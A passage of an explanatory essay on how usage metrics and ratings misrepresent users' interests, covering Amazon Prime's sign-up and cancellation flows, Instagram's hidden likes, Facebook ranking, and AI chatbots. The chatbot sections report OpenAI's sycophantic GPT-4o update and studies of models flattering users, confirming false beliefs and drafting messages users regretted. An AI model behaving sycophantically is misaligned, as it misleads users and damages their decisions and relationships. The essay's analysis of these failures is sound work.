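People who wanted to cancel Prime had to go through a process that Amazon named Iliad, which took at least six clicks on a computer. The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. This number has the same flaw as the count of sign-ups. Someone who starts to cancel and doesn't finish may have decided that Prime is worth keeping, but she may also have given up or believe that she has finished. A group of Amazon employees reported in 2020 that some customers left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

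Here the company's logs did contain a useful clue. *Order* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, cites evidence that many people who failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, and that they hadn't pressed a button to keep their membership and may just have gone to another page. People who had been persuaded to stay would be expected to behave differently. An analyst could have found this out without interviewing anyone, but only by checking what happened to the people the metric counted as successes.

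Reid Nelson, a former user-experience researcher at Amazon, testified that Iliad "was difficult to get into and difficult to complete", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over ‘duping’ Prime members*. Amazon presented studies that found the opposite and accused the FTC of misinterpreting the company's efforts to understand and improve customers' experience. A company that looks for problems will find some, so its lists of complaints shouldn't count as proof that most customers had those problems.

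### The ruling and the settlement

Before the trial, Judge John Chun agreed with the FTC that a federal law on automatically renewing online subscriptions covered Prime, and that Amazon had broken it by taking customers' billing details before showing them Prime's terms. He also found that two of the executives had the authority to control the sign-up and cancellation pages. He left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether people had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple, because he thought a reasonable jury could decide each question either way.

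The parties also disputed what Amazon's leaders understood. One internal document called unintentional enrollment "an unspoken cancer", and cancellation surveys showed that many customers had signed up by accident. But several employees testified that the number was small, and the executives said they didn't believe the pages were deceptive. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson who said neither Amazon nor the executives had done anything wrong.

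Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, so the jury never answered these questions. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as the law firm Willkie (2025) notes. The FTC estimates that 35 million people were affected, but this figure combines unwanted sign-ups with delayed cancellations, so it doesn't show how many people joined by mistake. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and prohibits one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

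### Hiding the likes on Instagram

Nobody outside Amazon can check how many of its lost sign-ups were mistakes. Much more is public about Project Daisy, in which Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone but its author. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, reconstructs the project from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Instagram's researchers measured both what people did and how they felt about it, so we can compare the two.

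The idea came partly from qualitative research, in which many teenagers and young adults described worrying about how many likes they would get and deleting posts that got few. One user who saw the new design said with relief, "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped".

From mid-November to late December 2019, Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the true loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. People gave 1.2% fewer likes, wrote 2.1% fewer comments, and spent 0.3% less time in the app. Teenagers also liked and commented less, but their time in the app did not change significantly.

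The researchers also surveyed users who had the prototype and users who did not. These are the average answers of about 5,500 younger users in the seventh week. Higher numbers mean more of what the question asked about.

| Question about the past seven days | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
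| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

As intended, young people compared likes less, but they didn't feel any better when they looked at their feeds. The draft paper still credits Daisy with improving teenagers' well-being. It seems to rely on a different question, which asked whether hiding likes would make Instagram better or worse for them personally. The average answer rose from 3.12 to 3.30, which is good evidence that young users liked the idea but weak evidence that their lives improved. A later survey of about 100,000 people found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) by 2%.

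The fall in likes is hard to count as a harm to users, because the project aimed to make likes matter less. It was bound to look bad on a metric that adds up likes, much as a clearer Prime page looks bad when judged by sign-ups. But users did describe a drawback to hiding likes. Some relied on the numbers to decide what was worth their time, and one said they might read a meme with a hundred thousand likes but not the same meme without the number.

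Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy and called it "a judgment call". They based the recommendation less on the survey than on praise from policy makers, the press and academics. The launch planned for March 2020 didn't happen, and a later document discussed blocking it because Daisy missed commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021, Instagram released Daisy as a setting that people had to turn on. Facebook had tested its own version in Australia and dropped it because likes weren't a major concern for most of its users.

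The draft paper criticizes Instagram for leaving the setting off by default, because some teenagers who would have benefited would never turn it on. That is fair, and the commercial targets give some reason to suspect Instagram's motives. But people disagreed about whether they wanted to see likes, and when the average benefit is this small, it is reasonable to let them choose.

### Posts that people called bad for the world

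Facebook went further than Instagram by trying to use survey answers to rank posts. In an experiment that The New York Times described in November 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and moved those posts lower in the feed.

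The change reduced how much of this content people saw, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a milder version that left more of the objectionable posts in place and didn't reduce visits, and the company approved it.

Kohavi and colleagues recommended a measure close to visits per user for Bing, reasoning that satisfied people come back. On Facebook, visits per user fell when the company demoted posts that its users disapproved of. Perhaps the people who visited less had been coming back to argue or out of habit and were better off, or perhaps they missed something they valued.

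The survey can't settle this either, because a post can be bad for the world and still worth seeing. Someone might call a video of police violence bad for the world and still be angry if Facebook hid it. The question is useful because it covers more than people's own enjoyment, as their values do. For the same reason, a company can't treat the answers as a list of what people want removed from their feeds.

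### Did the companies already know?

A skeptic could say that none of these cases is about research methods. Amazon had shop-alongs, and Instagram and Facebook had surveys. Managers knew what users thought and chose revenue or growth, so they would have ignored further interviews too.

One way to test this objection is to imagine an Amazon manager who sincerely wants to serve customers but has only usage data. The manager would see sign-ups fall after a change of wording and could conclude that customers preferred the old page. Good intentions wouldn't prevent this failure of measurement. People inside Amazon could recognize the mistake only because researchers had read complaints and watched customers shop.

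According to the complaint, the main question at a September 2018 meeting was how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose" to prevent unintended ones, so the managers there already understood the problem. By the time executives restored the old page in December 2020, the company had also estimated how many subscribers did not know they were members. If the FTC's account is right, the decision to restore the page resulted from poor incentives rather than a lack of evidence.

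The two kinds of failure are connected, though, because the metric also shaped managers' incentives. Amazon judged the Prime division largely by its number of subscribers, and the researchers' division partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated. Each side at the 2018 meeting argued for what would improve its own measure, and only the Prime division had authority over the page. If Amazon had instead judged Prime by the number of members who said they had meant to join, the clearer page would have changed that number from 4,000 to 3,990 in the more favorable case above, and the same ambitious managers would have had little reason to fight it.

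A better metric only helps if someone chooses to use it. The 2020 document criticized the focus on sign-ups and paid members, and proposed considering the effect on members' trust and the brand instead. A group of employees also proposed new measures that December, but Amazon's leaders kept the old page. People who joined by mistake paid the same fee as other members, so excluding them from the count would have made the business look smaller. It is not surprising that the people responsible for the business didn't adopt such a count.

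The skeptic's objection is weaker against Instagram and Facebook. Instagram measured what it needed to, found a small benefit and a small drawback, and made a defensible compromise. Facebook's managers do seem to have protected the number of visits, but they could not learn from their logs or survey whether people who visited less often were worse off. To find out, they would have had to follow up with those people and ask them.

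Bad incentives can also lead to worse measurement. The FTC alleges that an Amazon vice president told an employee who raised the sign-up problem that it was "not appropriate" to discuss it by email. Law360's *Ex-Amazon Worker Said Docs Could Lose FTC Suit, Jury Told* reports that in 2024 an Amazon researcher told a colleague that the company's records of customers' frustration with signing up "will be the thing that loses the case". A company that expects lawyers to quote its research has a reason to do less of it, but it will still collect sign-up counts automatically.

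## Approval ratings and users' interests in AI chatbots

Amazon's count of Prime sign-ups included people who didn't know they were joining. Chatbot companies seem to have much better evidence, because they can ask for an opinion on every answer. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who press them mean to rate the answer. From this explicit feedback, the company knows whether someone liked an answer, but it still has to guess whether the answer did them any good.

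In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that people in its tests had liked, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users".

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering chatbot

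OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The model wrote answers to a prompt, software scored them on several reward signals, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals included whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. Engineers decided how much each signal counted.

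OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for its April update. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot's main training signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 7. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 7.0. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery even though no engineer asked for it.

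Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs data this way before. But OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the change may have been in how much weight it gave them.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.

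Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The testers were experienced staff who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, so the episode is evidence for letting skilled people describe problems in their own words, but not for interviewing users, which OpenAI doesn't mention doing.

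The New York Times gave a somewhat different account after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but did not record it in their formal test results. In that case, managers would have had less excuse for missing it than OpenAI's version suggests.

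The Times reports, citing four employees, that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, which OpenAI called HH. OpenAI's own account mentions this metric only as "usage patterns". The rate of daily and weekly returns had by then become an important measure at the company. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' unease, and it decided to launch HH.

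OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The complaints don't prove that most people disliked HH. People who protest on social media are not a random sample of the 500 million who then used ChatGPT each week, and the A/B test favored HH. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, or most may have kept enjoying it. OpenAI's reason for withdrawing the model holds in either case, because the company was also worried about answers that fueled anger, encouraged impulsive acts or reinforced negative emotions, and a person can enjoy being told that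 their anger is justified.

Restoring the previous version solved only part of the problem, because that version was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. But it was better than its predecessors at mathematics and coding, and the company kept it. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, was less validating. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

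OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This addresses the mistake directly, though it will sometimes require managers to give up a measured gain because of a colleague's impression.

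### Why flattery earns good ratings

OpenAI's users may have liked HH for reasons other than its flattery, since the update changed several things at once. Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery. In one experiment, from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned some participants a chatbot designed to be sycophantic.

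People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers asked participants for quarrels resembling ones in which most outside readers had blamed the person asking, but nobody checked who was at fault in each real case, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The ratings are still not a reliable measure of users' interests, because people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better even though it had no better information about who was at fault.

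People may also fail to notice flattery. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people solved problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and then gave interviews. The great majority couldn't tell the two styles apart, and they rated both chatbots as highly helpful. Many of those who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had phrased their questions. But when the interviewers asked about chatbots in daily life, twelve participants described one contradicting itself to agree with them. Their ratings of the two chatbots didn't reflect their familiarity with this pattern.

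The newsletter Interconnects AI suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This fits personal quarrels well, because a user who asks about a quarrel with his sister has something to gain from hearing that he is right, while a paid rater reading the same answer does not.

Users can have good reason to want agreement from a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed Reddit discussions and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately seek affirming answers for emotional support. A thumbs-up from a grieving person who wanted comfort may accurately reflect their interests. But some users who wanted an honest opinion and received comfort instead also give a thumbs-up, and the company can't distinguish the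 two cases by the rating.

### Real conversations that people rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

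The researchers could not tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers used software to group and summarize the conversations instead of reading them. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

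The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which people pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines the two samples, and its rates of severe cases are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What may happen | Severe potential, all conversations | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
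| The chatbot confirms false or unfounded beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| The person hands over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| The person hands over important decisions or messages | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that severely risked distorting someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk in one of the three categories, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

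In a typical case from the last row, people asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative and sent its draft. Some came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The software identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings, so their low ratings are less surprising than they may seem. The researchers also couldn't know how the same people would have rated a different answer.

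The table does show that approval at the time was no warning of trouble. The company also rarely learns of users' regret, because someone whose message has ended a friendship has little reason to reopen the chat and report it. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and they consider this a lower bound.

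People who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving high ratings, which makes sense because someone who believes Claude helped him uncover a conspiracy has reason to be grateful. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had come out of such episodes, often called delusional spirals. Some had dismissed the concerns of family members and others around them at the time. Looking back, one said, "I was just wrong," and another described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity". The researchers recruited the participants from an online community for people who have been through a spiral, so the interviews can't show how many others never change their minds.

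### Do companies still train on ratings?

A company that trained directly on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward the conversations in the table's third column. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models had the same bias. They had Claude draft 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that did so most often in a trial. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model selected the best from larger and larger sets of them. If it favored disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

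This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the preference that the thumbs data suggest, but it did not correct for that preference either. The prompts were artificial, and the software that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies now rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays "a central role" in training, alongside data that AI models generate from written principles, but human feedback also includes the judgments of paid raters. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company "changed how we use feedback" after the GPT-4o episode and wants to measure long-term usefulness, but it doesn't explain what changed. The next generation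 of training methods may depend less on these ratings, but any method that learns from people's immediate reactions has the same timing problem.

### What happens after the rating

Suppose the woman who copies shopping lists for her father asks a chatbot whether her brother is selfish for never helping. The chatbot says he is and drafts a stern message to him. She feels understood, presses thumbs-up and sends the message. Her brother, who has been hiding the fact that he lost his job, stops answering her calls. Three weeks later she wishes she had phoned him instead, but she is still recorded as a satisfied user in the company's data.

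She rated the answer honestly. When she pressed the button, her brother hadn't read the message, so her rating could reflect only what she expected to happen. If people rate advice by how well they expect it to turn out, then

average rating = average outcome + average forecasting error

When people are as likely to be too hopeful as too gloomy, their errors cancel out and a large number of ratings gives a good estimate. Flattery is a problem because it pushes the errors in one direction. Suppose candid advice turns out at 6 on a ten-point scale and people expect 6, while flattering advice turns out at 5 and people expect 7. If individual expectations vary with a standard deviation of 2, then 100 ratings of each kind of advice estimate the average expectation to within about 0.4 points, and a million estimate it to within about 0.004. Collecting more ratings would therefore make the company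 more certain that the flattering advice was better, even though it turns out worse.

The delay between a rating and the outcome matters much less for some requests. A programmer who asks for a line of code can run it before rating it, and someone who asks for a Spanish word may see at once that the answer is in Italian. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of risk in conversations about relationships, where the outcome can take weeks to appear. Ratings are therefore least informative in some of the conversations where a company most needs to know how things turned out.

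Researchers can survey users again weeks after a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the control group.

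Right after the conversation, people who had talked about a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had also disappeared by the follow-up. An early measurement can therefore make a conversation look either better or worse than it turns out to be.

Waiting before asking people about the advice was not enough to show whether it had helped. Asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point more positively on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large among people who had followed advice about their hobbies, so although a company could have presented it as proof that its advice works, it may only mean that people who act on suggestions also tend to feel better, or to say so. The study covered a single conversation, with a filter that blocked harmful answers,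 so it provides little evidence about people who consult a chatbot every night.

Some effects appear only with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which people talked to an AI. A version designed to seek a relationship with them improved their mood at first, but the benefit faded, and their emotional and social health ended up no better. People who spent the month discussing emotional issues had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A single conversation had no such effect, so users' ratings of their first conversation could not have reflected it.

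*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people whose lives are getting worse may turn to chatbots for company, and almost two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey.

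### Why people come back

Return visits seem to address the delay between getting advice and seeing its results. If someone uses a chatbot again after living with the results of its advice, the advice can't have been too bad. OpenAI used this reasoning in an August 2025 statement. It rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, but said it pays attention to daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

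Interviews with people who ask AI for personal advice suggest that continued use can be a sign that a chatbot has not helped with the problem. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, in the summer of 2025. All had asked an AI how to handle friends, partners or relatives. About half said that it had done little or nothing for their relationships, yet most of them wanted to keep using it, for example to calm down. Those who said it had really helped tended to use it less over time. Some had learned to handle similar situations themselves, and others were wary of depending on a tool that so often gave them positive feedback.

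Suppose a chatbot has 100 users who want relationship advice. The 50 it helps most come back three times a month, and the other 50 come back eight times, for an average of 5.5 visits. If the company improves the chatbot so that it helps 20 of the second group as much as the first, the average falls to 4.5. In a long enough A/B test, the old version would get more visits per user.

Twenty-six interviews are too few to establish how common this pattern is, and people who learn something may still return with new problems. OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But competition makes it hard for companies to accept fewer return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the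 end of the year.

Wan and Hwang's interviews also help explain why people trust the advice. Most participants said that friends and family take their side unconditionally, and they went to an AI for a neutral view. But Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. These findings can both be true because the humans in that comparison were Reddit users and professional advice columnists rather than friends, so a chatbot could be more critical than a best friend and still be much more agreeable than a stranger.

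One participant, a blind man called Richard in the study, was heartbroken when his parents refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral. He believed they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they might be trying to protect him, both from more grief than he could bear and from getting hurt among so many people. After reading this, he was more willing to talk to them, and he says it brought the family closer.

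The AI could not have known what Richard's parents were thinking. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's states of mind, so a classifier might reasonably have flagged this conversation as risky. If the AI had guessed wrong, Richard might have liked the answer just as much that evening. What he did with the answer came out only in a later interview.

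Researchers who want such accounts have to decide when to ask for them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, followed its interviews with an optional diary. Participants looked back over the whole relationship, rather than writing daily entries, and described how it began, meaningful or difficult conversations, and moments of tension. The important moments could have come at any time, so a week of daily entries would probably have missed many of them. However, people looking back on old conversations know how things turned out, which may change how they remember them.

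### What ratings are still good for

The rating buttons are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and users can recognize many failures immediately, such as when the chatbot misunderstands the question, refuses a harmless request, invents a button that the software doesn't have or writes code that doesn't run. Their ratings can direct engineers to a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, which a dozen interviews would almost certainly miss.

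User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize its mistake with GPT-4o. In the two days after the launch, the company monitored what people were saying as well as how they were using the model. Written complaints were the most useful because they described the problem, such as ChatGPT calling users geniuses for no reason. Many thumbs-down ratings would have shown only that something was wrong.

Even a thumbs-down needs interpretation before it is used in training. Users may press it because the chatbot got a date wrong, or because it correctly told them their business plan would lose money. If the company penalizes both answers equally, it teaches the model to avoid unwelcome truths as well as factual errors. Anthropic receives the full conversation when a user rates it, so a reviewer could separate wrong answers from correct but unwelcome ones and use only the wrong ones as examples of failure.

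## Where people's own accounts mislead

People often explain their own behavior fluently but wrongly, and they can badly misjudge how much they do something or how well it works. Asking did reveal why the woman with the shopping list opened the meal plan, and which messages teenagers on Instagram hadn't wanted. But a company that asks someone why they pressed thumbs-down may get a wrong answer. The evidence goes back decades and applies to interviews as much as to surveys.

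### Reasons that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered.

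Interviews would probably have been a poor way to discover that a search result's position affects whether people click it. A company can measure the effect by shuffling the results and counting clicks.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Learning "ocean" and "moon" together made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but when the researchers asked for their reasons, they cited other things, such as Tide being the best-known brand or the one their mothers used. Those reasons may have been true, but they applied equally to students who hadn't seen the cue and gave the expected word half as often.

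People can even reverse cause and effect. Some students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was warm, and others watched one in which he was cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these things had made them like him less, but their dislike had actually affected how they saw his looks and accent. Someone who is furious about an unexpected charge might tell an interviewer that an app is ugly, and the company might then redesign the screen without addressing the charge.

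People also make the opposite mistake of crediting something that had no effect. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson recount, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and within a minute they typically thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

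Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior much as a stranger would, by choosing a cause that seems plausible. People's explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but not because they found it through introspection. This is a problem for laddering interviews, because a plausible answer may not be the real reason. A woman who copies out her father's shopping list may say she does it out of respect for his independence, whether or not that is why.

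But these experiments can't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of making it, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This seems fair to the shoppers, who may have compared the stockings carefully without considering their position. But it doesn't much help a product team that wants to know what caused people to click.

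### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test each person's explanations of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

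Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then sometimes showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

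More recent work suggests that many people in such experiments do notice and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. People objected to 56% of the swaps during the experiment. After the researchers explained the swaps, people picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, including ones they hadn't objected to, which makes it unlikely that they only noticed the swaps later.

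Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. These results don't prove that Johansson and colleagues' participants noticed too, since a card trick is more convincing than a computer error and people had more time to look in the later experiment. But a participant's failure to object is weak evidence that they didn't notice the wrong picture.

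The newer explanation is also a problem for interviewers, because it means that people will knowingly justify a choice they didn't make if they think the interviewer expects it. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People may therefore be less likely to correct an interviewer who looks like an expert and reads from an official log.

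Suppose the recipe company's log shows that a woman opened a dessert page, but her son was using her tablet. If the interviewer asks, "Why did you choose the chocolate cake?", she may come up with a reason. It would be safer to tell her first that the log contains mistakes, ask whether she remembers the visit, and only then ask about it.

### What people do know about their choices

People are much better at reporting how they weighed things they were consciously comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their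 choices.

The average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 for homes in one study and 0.86 in another. For movies it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people could have worked out their weights just by looking back at their own choices, as an outsider could. They showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers guessed less accurately than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people have some knowledge of their own reasoning that their behavior doesn't reveal.

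The samples matched the American population in age, race and gender, while much of the older research had used small groups of students. But the task made it easier to be accurate, because the attributes were on the screen, people reported their weights soon afterwards, and the researchers didn't ask about influences such as an option's position. The two lines of research are compatible if people know roughly what they were weighing but are often unaware of what else affected them. The woman with the list can probably say whether speed or price matters more to her in a recipe app, but probably not how a button's position affected her.

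### Misjudging time and speed

Memory can be a poor substitute for a log even when a question has nothing to do with motives. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both asked people how much they used phones or other digital media and recorded their actual use. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between reported and recorded use was 0.38, so differences in what people reported accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in what they did.

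A company couldn't fix people's reports of their phone use with a standard correction, because they err in both directions. In 49 comparisons of average reported use with average logged use, the reports were too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of the logs in only three. Phone use is hard to remember because it consists of many brief episodes, often in the middle of something else.

Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use (0.25), but this is less clearly a failure of self-report. As the smartphone interviews showed, an hour of games can be a welcome break for one person and a waste of time for another, so a good measure of problems wouldn't simply track hours.

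People can also misjudge whether a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI. They expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

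The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up study suggested AI sped programmers up, but that the estimate was unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or kept some tasks out of the experiment, probably those where AI helped most. But the programmers in the earlier study were still wrong about AI's effect on their own work, because they believed it was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

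These findings partly support Adam Mosseri's complaint about self-reported surveys at Instagram, but only for questions better answered with a log or a stopwatch.

### Instructions compared with past choices

People increasingly give AI systems written instructions, so it matters whether those instructions or their past behavior is the better guide to what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two. Their 267 American subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices in view, they then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

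Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and another copy the subject's instructions, and had both predict the subject's new choices. Each subject's bonus depended on a randomly selected choice, either their own or one the AI had made for them, so subjects had a reason to take every step seriously. They didn't know that the researchers would use their final choices to grade the AI, so they had no reason to stick to what they had written.

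| What the AI knew about the subject | Correct predictions | Out of 13 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
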